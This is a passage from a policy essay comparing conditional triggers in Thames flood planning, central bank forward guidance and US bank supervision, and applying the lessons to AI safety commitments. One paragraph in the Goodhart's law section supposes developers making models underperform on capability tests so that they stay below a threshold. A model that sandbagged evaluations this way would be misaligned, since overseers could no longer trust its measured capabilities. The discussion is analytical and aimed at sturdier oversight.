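So the case for a trigger depends on a dated forecast and a fairly demanding claim about the trigger's reliability. One of the two officials gave a capability a 0.4 chance of arriving by 2028, and the other gave it a 0.1 chance. With a failure rate of 0.1, the expected loss from waiting is 59 times the probability of the condition, which is 23.6 for her and 5.9 for him. She should build the safeguard now and he should wait. A failure rate of 0.02 would reduce her expected loss to 7.9, so she could agree to wait as well. Improving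 the test may therefore be an easier way to get their agreement than settling the date.

### Goodhart's law

A test may stop being reliable once it carries a penalty. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, after the established relation between the money supply, incomes and interest rates had failed. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more simply, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

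In the invented AI rule, a developer has a reason to keep its models' measured level below 40 hours. It could train a model to do badly on the test, put less effort into getting the model's best performance, or give the tester an early version. If such behaviour raised the trigger's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss from waiting in the example would rise from 17.7 to 76.5. Reliability estimates based on tests taken when nothing depended on the result will probably be too optimistic.

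People can also lower an indicator without cheating but move the danger elsewhere. The Environment Agency sometimes closes the Thames Barrier to reduce river flooding in west London after heavy rain. It proposes to phase this out by 2035, which would help to keep closures below the limit. The change would reduce wear on the barrier, but the agency expects it to increase flood risk in parts of west London, and the number of closures would not reflect that increase.

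The best protection is an indicator that can't be influenced by the people who pay for the response. A landowner, for example, can't change the sea level in the estuary by delaying work on a wall. AI has few such indicators, so a rule has to rely more on outside testers, tasks that developers haven't seen, and several measures at once.

### Time inconsistency

Even an honest measurement may not lead to action. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out when the time comes, a problem called time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But people expect that once there are enough houses, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood, so they build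 anyway and the government pays for the defences.

The Thames has a mild version of this problem. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, the number of homes in the area covered by London's flood plan rose from 500,000 to 586,000. Population growth would explain much of that increase even if nobody was counting on future defences, but every new home makes it harder to refuse protection later. In the outer estuary, which is mostly marsh, the agency plans to maintain the existing defences and accept more frequent flooding, a policy that is fairly easy to keep while few people live there. The Greenwich Wire (2026) reports that nearer the barrier, the agency has warned against ground-floor homes in planning applications, and the local council now proposes taller buildings along part of the riverside.

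The same thing can happen to an if-then commitment. Suppose a developer promises to withhold any model that crosses a threshold. The promise immediately brings benefits worth 30, such as customer trust and lighter regulation, and the developer would lose 20 by keeping it. Making and keeping the promise would leave the developer 10 better off, so it may be sincere. But once a model crosses the threshold, the developer already has the 30 and can avoid losing the 20 by releasing the model. It will gain by breaking the promise unless fines or lost trust would lead to losses greater than 20.

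Nothing in this example depends on new evidence. But a developer that drops a promise because it has learned that the threshold was badly chosen has a good reason. Outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart, since a developer that just wants to launch its model will also point to new evidence. A release condition written beforehand helps because it specifies what evidence would count.

Other remedies are to make the response automatic, raise the penalty, or give the decision to someone who doesn't gain from delay. All three make it harder to break a promise for bad reasons, but the first two also make it harder to break one for good reasons. A government therefore needs to be surer of the threshold the more firmly it binds itself or a company.

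### Plans built on signposts

Planners in other fields have developed methods for acting when they can't predict the future. In assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND described in 1993, planners identify the assumptions on which an existing plan's success depends. They then choose signposts, which are signs that one of those assumptions may be failing. Later methods give each signpost a trigger, a critical value at which planners take further action.

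*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines signposts with maps of possible sequences of decisions. Planners first identify the conditions under which each action would stop meeting the plan's objectives, called the action's tipping point. The date when the action reaches its tipping point is its "sell-by date", which depends on the scenario. For example, a dyke might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre, which could take 40 years or 80. The tipping point is a conditional forecast, and planners combine it with a forecast of the sea level to estimate the sell-by date.

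They draw the results like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and stations mark where planners can change to another line. In one illustration, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements. Actions A and D work for the next 100 years in every scenario. Action B lasts only about another five years, after which planners have to change again. Action C also works for 100 years, except in one scenario. If C is cheap, planners may reasonably choose it and watch for signs of that scenario, provided they can still switch if those signs appear.

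Haasnoot and her colleagues tried the method on the Dutch part of the Rhine delta, concentrating on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water. They estimated that the current plan would be good enough for about 30 years, and that improvements to the existing system could add about ten more. They think a sell-by date only has to be roughly right. For example, an estimate of 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest is precise enough if the next action takes ten years to complete, because planners can begin by year 30. But if an AI developer needs four months for its safeguards and can place the tipping point only somewhere in the next three years, it would have to begin at once or rely on frequent tests.

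There is little evidence that such plans work better than ordinary ones. Haasnoot and colleagues heavily simplified the Rhine case and offer it only as a first test. They also quote Dewar's point that watching one plan over time can't prove that a planning method works, since nobody is running a rival plan alongside it.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The plan for London is among the best-known applications of this approach. The government approved it in 2012, and it sets out how to manage tidal flooding until the end of the century. The required heights of the walls are fixed for each stage of the work, but their deadlines can change. The Environment Agency reviews ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The indicators are:

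- sea level, extreme water levels and river flows
- the condition of the defences and the operation of the barrier
- people and property, erosion and habitat
- the social and commercial value of the river, and attitudes to flood risk

The Environment Agency completed the first review in 2016 and changed no dates. It also found gaps in the monitoring. It had no data on waves, couldn't accurately measure the habitat between high and low tide, and had no results on land-use planning.

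By then the barrier had already closed 50 times in a single winter, 2013–14, more than twice as often as in any earlier year, and London's mayor, Boris Johnson, had called for a review of the city's flood plans, as Carbon Brief reported. The agency concluded that one winter was too little to establish a trend. This was reasonable, since the limit applies to an average and most years had five closures or fewer. But the number of closures varies so much that even in 2021 the agency found no statistically significant increase. If it had insisted on one before changing the plan, it would have been requiring proof of danger before it acted.

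Instead, it relied on projections. Sea level at the mouth of the estuary had risen by about 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. The agency adopted the highest official scenario, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, where the original plan had assumed 90 centimetres by 2100. Brand and Haigh's tool then simulated how often the barrier would have to close, allowing for tidal cycles, storm surges, river flows and the accuracy of forecasts. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the results:

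| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency moved the upstream deadline by 15 years while the average number of closures was still far below 50, because it was acting on a forecast of when the average would reach that limit. The plan therefore uses both kinds of forecast. The limit of 50 stayed the same through two reviews while the agency recalculated the date from new evidence, so the error in the old date did not require redesigning the defences.

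Two of the other changes came from more realistic estimates of how long the work takes. The agency now allows more time for planning downstream, and it brought forward the choice about the barrier to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. To keep the options open until 2040, the agency also has to secure land for each of them.

Even the new dates may be too late. Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* describes a *Financial Times* report from August 2026 in which senior agency officials said the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They estimated that a new one would cost £20 billion or more and take up to 30 years to build. If it took 30 years, a decision in 2040 would produce a new barrier in 2070, ten to twenty years after London needed it. A decision in 2026 would produce one in 2056, too late if London needed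 it by 2050.

The same report forecasts that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the walls upstream. Some officials also doubt that the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part. The agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length.

Haigh gave a similar warning in a 2023 interview reproduced in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*. He was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, but only if the agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its forecasts and raised the walls. The article also quotes a critic, Cloke, who compares the agency's approach to leaving the roof off a house to see whether it rains, and points out that London got its barrier 31 years after the 1953 flood showed it needed one.

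The agency has good reasons to wait, because four of the seven options have very similar balances of costs and benefits, and better projections could show which is best. But waiting makes sense only while there is still time to use those projections. So far the reviews have moved the main deadlines earlier or left them unchanged, and the officials' new estimate also supports an earlier date. If the agency expects its next review to bring the date forward again, it already has a reason to move it now.

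## Central banks and promises tied to conditions

When a central bank changes its statements about future interest rates, people borrow and spend differently straight away, whereas the Environment Agency can change a date in its plan without affecting the tides. Since 2008, central banks have tried tying these statements to dates and to conditions, and economists have studied the results in detail.

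### Why central banks talk about future rates

In a recession, a central bank cuts its short-term interest rate to make borrowing cheaper. It can't cut far below zero, because savers would switch to cash. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reached that limit in December 2008, and the Bank of England cut its rate to 0.5% a few months later.

Both could still bring down longer-term rates, which depend on where lenders expect short-term rates to go. Suppose lenders expect a short-term rate of 0% for two years, then 1%, 2% and 3% in the following three. A five-year loan should cost roughly the average, 1.2% a year. If the central bank persuades lenders that the first rise will come a year later, the expected path becomes 0% for three years, then 1% and 2%. The average falls by half, to 0.6%, without any change in today's rate.

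Statements meant to have this effect are called forward guidance, and central banks have worded them in three ways. Open-ended guidance gives only a vague period, such as "for some time". Calendar-based guidance specifies a date, and state-contingent guidance specifies economic conditions, such as a level of unemployment.

Any of these can be either a forecast or a promise. English and Sack (2024), in *Challenges Around the Fed's Monetary Policy Framework and Its Implementation*, distinguish the two with terms from earlier research. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a central bank's forecast of its own conduct and leaves it free to do something else. Odyssean guidance is a binding promise, named after Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. State-contingent guidance is a conditional forecast if it is Delphic and an if-then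 commitment if it is Odyssean.

A central bank's statement that interest rates will stay low can raise or reduce spending, depending on whether people take it as a promise or a forecast. If the bank promises to keep rates low even after the economy has recovered, people expect a stronger recovery and somewhat higher inflation, which gives them a reason to spend now. If people hear only a forecast, they may conclude that the bank expects a long slump, and spend less. The promise is also time-inconsistent, because the bank will want to raise rates once the recovery arrives.

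### The Federal Reserve moves from dates to conditions

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, began in 2008 with open-ended wording about how long rates would stay low. In August 2011 it switched to a date, saying that rates would probably stay near zero at least until mid-2013, and by September 2012 it had extended this to mid-2015. Jerome Powell, then a Fed governor and later its chair, wrote in *Discussion of the paper "Language after Liftoff"* (2016) that the Committee never settled on a single explanation of whether the date was a forecast or a promise. Ben Bernanke, the chair at the time of the guidance, described it as what the Committee would do in the scenarios it thought most likely, which makes it a forecast (the Delphic reading).

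People seem to have learned something about the Fed's conditions from the date as well. Powell cites a study by Engen, Laubach and Reifschneider, which used surveys of professional forecasters and found that the weight they thought the Fed put on unemployment and idle capacity roughly doubled between March 2011 and March 2012. The forecasters had inferred from the date that the Fed would wait for a stronger recovery than they had assumed.

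In December 2012 the Committee replaced the date with conditions. It would keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, its projection of inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and long-term inflation expectations remained stable. Powell explains that the Committee wanted investors to revise their forecasts of the first rate rise as economic data came in, without waiting for it to announce a new date. He says the aim was not to provide more stimulus.

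US unemployment fell from 8.0% in December 2012 to 6.2% in April 2014, while inflation stayed below 2%. The Fed's thresholds had ruled out an interest rate rise until one of them was crossed, but did not require a rise afterwards, and the Fed waited until December 2015.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

The Bank of England adopted similar guidance in August 2013. UK unemployment had been around 8% for four years and growth was picking up. The Bank worried that investors would respond to a few good months by expecting higher interest rates, which would raise borrowing costs and halt the recovery.

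The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) sets out the rule. The Monetary Policy Committee intended to keep its rate at 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. That intention would lapse if any of three "knockouts" occurred:

- The Committee thought it more likely than not that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead would be 2.5% or more, half a point above its target.
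- The public's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer firmly tied to the target.
- The Financial Policy Committee, a separate body at the Bank, judged that low rates posed a significant threat to financial stability which regulators could not contain by other means.

The knockouts are escape clauses, written more carefully than most. The first gives a number and a method, which was for each member to average the probabilities for the relevant quarters. The second is vaguer, because the Committee named no figure. The third left the decision to a different committee, although some people, including the Bank's governor, sat on both.

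The Bank said it preferred conditions to a date because almost any change in the economy would alter the right date for a rise, and people could not work out from a date which changes would matter or by how much. If the Bank moved the date, they might think it had broken its word. But the Bank also recognised that conditions might influence households less than a date would, because households would have to know the current unemployment rate and have some idea where it was heading.

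It chose unemployment after rejecting several other indicators. Nobody can observe the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) is familiar to the public, but statisticians revise it heavily. Since 1993, first estimates had shown annual growth climbing above 3% on four occasions, and revisions erased two of these within six months. By 2013 the revised figures showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. A central bank that had promised to act when growth passed 3% would have acted at the wrong times. Unemployment figures are steadier, and revisions to them are small.

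The Bank insisted that 7% unemployment was "a 'threshold', not a 'trigger'". It used "trigger" to mean only an automatic trigger, which would have obliged it to raise rates as soon as unemployment reached 7%. Its own rule was a discretionary trigger that obliged the Committee only to reassess. The Bank thought no single indicator could summarise the economy well enough to justify an automatic rate rise, especially when nobody knew why British productivity had been so weak. It accepted that investors would find a discretionary trigger less informative.

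#### How the threshold failed, and how it didn't

In August 2013 the Bank expected unemployment to stay above 7% until about 2016. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, was also too pessimistic, forecasting in December that unemployment would reach 7% in the second quarter of 2015 (OBR, 2013). Unemployment had already averaged 7.1% over the three months to November, although the figure was not published until January. In February 2014, six months after introducing the threshold, the Bank replaced it with looser guidance. The Bank said it would wait for more of the economy's spare capacity to be used up before raising rates, and that any rises would be gradual and limited.

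Critics took this as proof that central banks should not announce plans. David Miles, a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, replied that the Committee had announced a conditional rule and kept to it. In *What is the right amount of guidance?*, Miles (2014) collected headlines and news reports that had called the guidance a promise to keep rates low. Others saw that it wasn't a promise and complained that the Bank was being evasive. Miles also denied that the guidance was ever meant to be Odyssean. A promise of higher inflation later might help a country with falling prices, as Japan had been, but UK inflation had been above target for most of the period since 2007.

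Miles also estimated how far interest rates could have been from the right level if the Bank had made a real promise. He simulated 1,000 possible futures for the UK economy, in which the Committee was uncertain about spare capacity, productivity, the underlying growth rate and the effect of interest rates. The right interest rate had a 10% chance of exceeding 5% within 18 months and a 10% chance of staying around zero for two years. If the Bank had committed itself to the median path, its rate after four years would have had a 10% chance of being at least 2.5 percentage points too low and a 10% chance of being at least 2 points too high. The model is very simple, and Miles chose its parameters by judgement, but the result would hold in any model with as much uncertainty.

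Miles's defence holds for the rule but not for the choice of unemployment as its indicator. The Bank did not raise interest rates until November 2017. If 7% unemployment had been an automatic trigger, the Bank would have had to raise them in early 2014, more than three years before it thought a rise was right. It avoided that mistake because it had kept its discretion. The Bank had been wrong about how quickly unemployment would fall and about what 7% unemployment would mean for inflation, but the two errors roughly cancelled out, so people who had misread the guidance as a promise of low rates until 2016 were right about the rates.

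The threshold was still of limited use, because investors could learn almost nothing more from it after six months. The early result on the virology exam suggests that AI companies could have the same problem with a capability test. A rule that requires only a review can still work after such a surprise, but its effect then depends on the review.

### Evidence on dates and conditions

By the mid-2010s many economists thought that central banks should state the conditions under which they would change rates. In *Language after liftoff* (2017), Feroli, Greenlaw and colleagues reviewed the Fed's statements since 1999 and judged whether each was based on time or on data. They concluded that the Fed had relied too heavily on time-based statements. If the Fed indicates when rates will rise, investors pay less attention to economic news, and the Fed finds it hard to change course without losing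 credibility. They recommended that the Fed give dates only in unusual circumstances and otherwise explain how rates will respond to new information.

Powell, discussing an earlier version of the paper, accepted that dates have these drawbacks but disagreed with many of the classifications, which are matters of judgement. His best counterexample is the "taper tantrum" of 2013. The Fed had said, without giving a date, that it would keep buying bonds until the outlook for jobs improved substantially. Long-term interest rates jumped when officials suggested they might soon reduce the purchases. Feroli and his co-authors blamed time-based guidance, but they conceded that the open-ended commitment had already left markets open to a shock. The condition was so vague that investors had little idea when the Fed would consider it met. Powell added that some policies can't be described without mentioning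 time, such as a plan to raise rates gradually.

*Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) compared open-ended, calendar-based and state-contingent guidance across several countries. It measured how strongly government bond yields responded to economic news, and how much professional forecasters disagreed about future interest rates. Yields generally responded less to news when a central bank was giving guidance, but calendar-based guidance with a short horizon made them respond more.

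To explain the exception, Ehrmann and colleagues built a model in which traders learn from market prices as well as from the central bank. Prices normally combine what many traders know separately. When the bank publishes a date, traders rely on it and put less of their own information into prices, so everyone learns less from the market. If the bank's information is only a little better than before, traders may become more uncertain overall and react more strongly to later news. In *Comment on "Can more public information raise uncertainty?"*, Campbell (2019) welcomed the model but advised caution about the finding it was meant to explain.

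Neither study shows that conditions are better than dates. A muted response to news is not always a success. The Bank of England wanted investors to react less to good news in 2013, whereas the Fed had adopted thresholds so that they would react to it. Central banks also choose their type of guidance to suit the circumstances, so a comparison between countries that used dates and countries that used conditions partly reflects how bad their recessions were.

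### The Federal Reserve waits for full employment

The Fed's next set of conditions kept it from acting when it should have. The Bank of England's had failed in the opposite way. Unemployment reached the Bank's threshold years early, and the Bank rightly did nothing.

The Fed had good reasons for the design. In December 2015 the Committee had raised rates because unemployment was 5%, close to its 4.9% estimate of full employment, and it expected higher inflation to follow. By July 2019 unemployment had fallen to 3.7%, inflation was still below the 2% target, and the Fed was cutting rates. Many officials concluded that they had acted on a bad forecast and delayed a recovery in jobs.

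Richard Clarida led the work on the new policy framework that the Fed adopted in August 2020, when he was its vice chair. In *The Federal Reserve's New Framework and Outcome-Based Forward Guidance*, Clarida (2021) pointed out that officials' median estimate of the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation had fallen from 5.5% in 2012 to 4%. An institution that has to revise this estimate so often should be wary of raising rates because unemployment has fallen below it. Officials had also reduced their estimate of the normal interest rate from 4.25% to 2.5%. With a lower normal rate, the Fed would have less room to cut in a recession, so its rate would reach zero more often and inflation would tend to stay below target.

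Clarida reported simulations of 500 possible futures, each 25 years long:

| Rule | Time with rates at the lower limit | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| A standard interest-rate rule | 38% | 1.2% |
| Keep rates at the limit until inflation has averaged 2% over a year | 15% | 2.3% |

Clarida's case resembles the one for conditional AI policy, which also replaces unreliable forecasts with observed conditions.

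In September 2020 the Committee said it expected to keep rates near zero until two conditions were met: the labour market had reached what the Committee judged to be maximum employment, and inflation had reached 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. The rule in Clarida's simulations had only an inflation condition.

Inflation passed 2% in March 2021 and 5% in October. In December the Committee agreed that inflation had more than met its condition, but it left rates near zero because it didn't think employment had reached its maximum. Several members thought employment was nearly there. The Committee first raised rates in March 2022, and inflation peaked at 6.8% that June.

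#### "And" instead of "or"

English and Sack blame the way the 2020 guidance combined its conditions. The Fed had to wait until both the employment and inflation conditions were met before raising rates. Under the 2012 guidance, it could raise rates if either unemployment fell far enough or projected inflation rose too high.

| Unemployment | Inflation | 2012 guidance | 2020 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
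| High | Low | Hold | Hold |
| Low | Low | Free to raise | Hold |
| High | High | Free to raise | Hold |
| Low | High | Free to raise | Free to raise |

The third row is where the Fed found itself in 2021, or thought it did. To see how much the difference matters, take a formula that the Fed publishes as one benchmark for interest rates, the balanced-approach rule:

rate = r + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + 2 × (u* − u).

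Here r is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, π is inflation, u is unemployment, and u* is unemployment at full employment. With the estimates that Clarida gives for January 2012, the values in the 2012 thresholds produce

2.25 + 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 × (5.5 − 6.5) = 3.

So the rule could call for a rate of at most about 3% while the guidance still required the Fed to hold, provided that inflation was no higher than projected. The 2020 guidance had no such limit, because every extra point of inflation added 1.5 points to the formula while the actual rate stayed near zero. With 5% inflation and 3.8% unemployment, and the Fed's estimates from 2021, the formula gives

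0.5 + 5 + 0.5 × 3 + 2 × (4 − 3.8) = 7.4.

English and Sack estimate that the actual gap was about 8 percentage points by the time the Fed had met its conditions, compared with about 1 point in the earlier episode. They recommend that any future guidance limit how far rates can depart from a normal rule.

A developer with two safety tests faces the same choice. In 2025, models matched top virologists on a written exam but gave novices no measurable help in a laboratory trial. A developer that had promised safeguards if a model passed either test would have had to add them, but not if its promise had required a pass on both tests, however high the exam scores went. Acting on either test causes more false alarms than requiring both, so it suits cheap safeguards better than a halt in development.

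#### The forward guidance trap

Orphanides (2023), in *The Forward Guidance Trap*, puts more emphasis on another change of wording. In July 2020 the Fed said it would hold rates until it was confident that the economy was "on track" to meet its goals. In September it said it would hold them until the economy had met those goals. Interest rates affect prices only after a delay, so a central bank that waits for the outcome will respond late. A fixed rate also becomes more stimulating as expected inflation rises, because the cost of borrowing after inflation falls. Orphanides calls this the forward guidance trap. By holding its rate fixed during an inflation surge, the Fed was in effect loosening policy.

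The European Central Bank (ECB) was also slow to respond to inflation because of a promise, but for a different reason. It had promised to raise rates only after it stopped adding to its bond holdings, and it had scheduled its bond purchases far ahead, so a promise that looked conditional depended on dates set in advance. In December 2020, for example, it committed to continuing one purchase programme until at least March 2022. By March 2022 investors expected euro-area inflation to average more than 4% over the next two years, and the ECB was still buying bonds. It ended its net purchases on July 1 and raised rates on July 21, when inflation was already above 8%. The Fed also wanted to finish its bond purchases before raising rates, which added to its own delay.

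Orphanides wants central banks to publish a simple rule that links interest rates to the inflation forecast. He judges the outlook from inflation swaps, contracts whose price reflects expected inflation. During 2021, these already pointed to higher interest rates in the US and the euro area. In Japan, expected inflation over two and five years stayed well below 2%, so he thinks the Bank of Japan was right to keep its policy loose.

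But a rule based on forecasts would have helped only if the Fed had used the right forecasts. In June 2021 the median Committee member expected inflation to fall to slightly above 2% in 2022 and 2023. With those projections, neither the Bank of England's inflation knockout nor the Fed's own inflation threshold of 2012 would have released the Fed from its guidance, although unemployment had already fallen below the 6.5% threshold of 2012. The Fed had tied its guidance to outcomes because it distrusted its forecasts, and in 2021 outcomes would have been the better guide if the Fed had been willing to act on inflation alone.

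#### How economists divide the blame

Studies of the episode agree that the guidance delayed the Fed's response but disagree about how much to blame the new framework behind it. Under that framework, the Fed would aim for inflation that averaged 2% over time, letting it run above 2% after a period below. The Fed would also respond when employment fell short of its maximum, but not simply because employment exceeded it.

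In *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, Eggertsson and Kohn (2023) hold both features partly responsible. Interest rates affect inflation with a delay, so a central bank that never acts in advance against an overheating labour market will let inflation run too high on average. The September guidance made this bias worse, because the Fed had promised to wait for maximum employment before raising rates, however high inflation rose. The Fed also misjudged maximum employment, because people moving between industries after the pandemic made the labour market look weaker than it was.

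Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, conclude that neither feature limited the response. They read the Committee's statements and minutes and its leaders' speeches through the end of 2022. The average target would have held the Fed back only while average inflation was below 2%, but inflation averaged 3.8% at an annual rate from August 2020 to May 2021. The promise to ignore employment above the maximum couldn't have mattered either, because officials did not think they had reached the maximum until March 2022. Romer and Romer instead blame a subtler change, the Fed's new description of maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal", which in practice meant a very strong labour market. Officials felt bound by their guidance to reach that goal before they fought inflation, and they were also reluctant to act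 in advance.

The timing makes Romer and Romer's case against the average target convincing. Their evidence is weaker on what the Fed would have done without the framework, because officials explain their decisions in terms of whatever framework they have. Almost all forecasters expected the inflation to pass, so some delay was likely under any rule. Eggertsson and Kohn accept that earlier rate rises would have reduced inflation only somewhat, since supply problems and the war in Ukraine raised prices around the world.

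Few people thought the guidance reckless when the Fed issued it. English and Sack find that financial markets barely reacted. Inflation swap prices implied inflation below the Fed's target in each of the next five years, and bond dealers gave only a 14% chance that consumer-price inflation would average above 2.5% over that period. The guidance suited the outcome that nearly everyone expected, but the Fed had not tested it against other outcomes.

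The Fed's statement included an escape clause, which said that it would be prepared to adjust policy if risks emerged that could impede its goals. The Fed never used it. English and Sack describe the clause as boilerplate, placed far from the guidance it qualified. They suspect officials feared that people would not believe future guidance if the Fed abandoned this guidance. Disagreement within the Committee might also have prompted a change, but Eggertsson and Kohn count no dissents between September 2020, when two members dissented, and June 2022. They suggest that members may have treated the policy as settled until the economy met the conditions.

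In November 2022, Fed Chair Powell said of the promise to wait for both conditions, "I don't think I would do that again."

### Rules, scenarios and present practice

None of these economists concludes that central banks should go back to promises tied to dates. Eggertsson and Kohn still consider conditions far preferable, but want them to be flexible and to include escape clauses that officials are ready to use. They accept that investors would then be less certain about future rates. A promise works by ruling out some of the bank's later choices, so every escape clause weakens it.

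Orphanides's alternative, a published rule, would cover every combination of inflation and employment, including unexpected ones. Miles had doubted in 2014 that such a rule was practical, because committee members use several models, rely partly on judgement, disagree with one another and are replaced over time. A formula that described their decisions accurately would be too complicated for the public to follow, and a simple one would often be wrong. Orphanides answers that the rule need only be a benchmark, which the bank would revise from time to time. The Fed already publishes such benchmark rules, but in 2021 it followed its guidance instead.

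In August 2025 the Fed revised its framework, dropping the plan to make up for low inflation with higher inflation later and the language about responding to "shortfalls" of employment. English and Sack had recommended both changes. *Pandemic and War Inflation* (Lipińska, Martínez García and Schwartzman, 2025), part of the Committee's background material, compares how different countries' central banks responded to the surge. The new framework is meant to apply across a wider range of conditions and doesn't assume that rates will often be near zero. It doesn't specify how the Fed would word its guidance if rates were near zero.

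Bernanke's 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast, partly to explain its policy choices. It also recommended that the Bank stop publishing fan charts, which show uncertainty as bands of probability around a central path. Readers can't tell from a fan chart what would cause high inflation or how the Bank would respond. A scenario can describe a cause, such as an energy shock that leads workers to demand higher wages, and the interest rates that would follow. The Bank has since published scenarios in some of its reports.

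These are conditional forecasts, not commitments, so the Bank can change its mind. They therefore have much less influence on long-term rates than a promise would. Readers can also misjudge how likely a scenario is, as they did with RCP8.5 in climate science, unless the Bank gives at least a rough probability.

Published scenarios may be most useful when rates are well above zero and central banks don't need to make promises. The Cleveland Fed's *Forward Guidance and Monetary Policy Communications* (2024), a speech to a conference at the Bank of Japan, argues that forward guidance would work better in a crisis if central banks communicated better in normal times. If people have already seen how a bank responds to different conditions, it has less to explain in an emergency. Officials may also learn from writing scenarios. Romer and Romer could not tell from the record whether the Fed had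 decided to let inflation rise until employment recovered, or had never considered that inflation might reach its target before then. Publishing a scenario for that case in September 2020 would have required the Committee to decide how it would respond.

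## Triggers that fired late or measured the wrong thing

The Fed was late to raise rates in 2022, partly because its guidance made it wait for outcomes. Bank supervisors and disaster insurers have written rules with a similar weakness. An outcome indicator measures harm that has already begun, while a leading indicator changes before the harm begins. Three of the triggers below used mostly outcome indicators, and the fourth used a forecast.

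| Trigger | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision (1991) | A bank's capital relative to its assets | The boundaries between five categories | Increasingly severe restrictions, ending in closure |
| World Bank pandemic bonds (2017) | Cases, deaths, spread, elapsed time and growth | Several conditions at once, including 250 deaths and 12 weeks | Investors' money goes to poor countries |
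| Credit Suisse's capital bonds (used in 2023) | The bank's capital ratio, or the regulator's judgement that the bank would fail | 7% or 5.125% for the ratio | Bondholders lose everything |
| Flood aid in Bangladesh (2020) | Forecast water level | 20.35 metres | Poor households receive cash |

### Bank capital

In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US regulators acted too slowly against failing lenders, and taxpayers paid for much of the damage. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action. Its purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund, which repays depositors when a bank fails (12 U.S.C. § 1831o). If regulators close a bank while its assets still cover its debts, the fund should lose little or nothing.

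The indicator is capital, the stated value of a bank's assets minus its debts. A bank that falls below the second of the five categories must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close it.

The system had an easy start, with no bank failures between June 2004 and January 2007. Then more than 300 banks failed in about four years, costing the fund almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by Congress's auditors, examined the failures up to September 2010 and found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action because of low capital and then failed had cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through the process.

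That comparison leaves out the banks that recovered, so it can't show that the system did no good. Regulators told GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But it was supposed to close failing banks before they cost the fund much, and it clearly didn't.

Capital is a late indicator because a bank can take months to recognise its losses. For example, if a bank has lent $100 million and owes its depositors $92 million, its capital is 8% of its assets. If property prices then fall and borrowers will never repay $9 million of the loans, the bank is insolvent by $1 million. Its reported capital stays at 8% until it recognises the losses, which may take many months of missed payments and new valuations. Reported capital can then fall from 8% to below zero within a quarter or two, which leaves supervisors almost no time to use the milder measures that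 the law provides for the capital categories in between.

GAO tested whether alternatives to capital, financial ratios that researchers had linked to bank failures in the 1990s, could predict failures one to two years ahead. Measures of asset quality (such as how many loans borrowers had stopped repaying) and liquidity (how easily a bank could raise cash) were important predictors, and were better than capital at identifying banks that failed without ever entering prompt corrective action. GAO fitted its model to the same crisis, so the model might do less well in the next one, but GAO had not chosen the ratios with hindsight.

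Regulators could tell which banks were in trouble without the model. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. Yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before a bank failed or entered prompt corrective action. The law required them to act only once capital fell, and left action on earlier signs, such as bad loans or poor management, to their discretion.

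GAO had already found this in the year that Congress passed the law. It reported on 72 cases of bank supervision and found that capital was typically a lagging indicator of a bank's problems. It judged that regulators should have been tougher in 37 of the cases.

Capital is still an attractive indicator for a binding rule because every bank reports it and it is harder to dispute than an examiner's opinion of the management. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed in 2011, 23 wanted to change the system. They most favoured adjusting the capital categories for each bank's riskiness and raising the required ratios. Their third choice was adding a second trigger, such as asset quality, which would catch problems sooner but might be hard to put into practice. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and the regulators generally agreed.

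A run can cause a bank to fail before its capital ratio falls. When withdrawals caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail in March 2023, its reported figures still put it in the top capital category. Those figures left out most of the losses on its bonds, which had fallen in value as interest rates rose.

### Pandemic bonds

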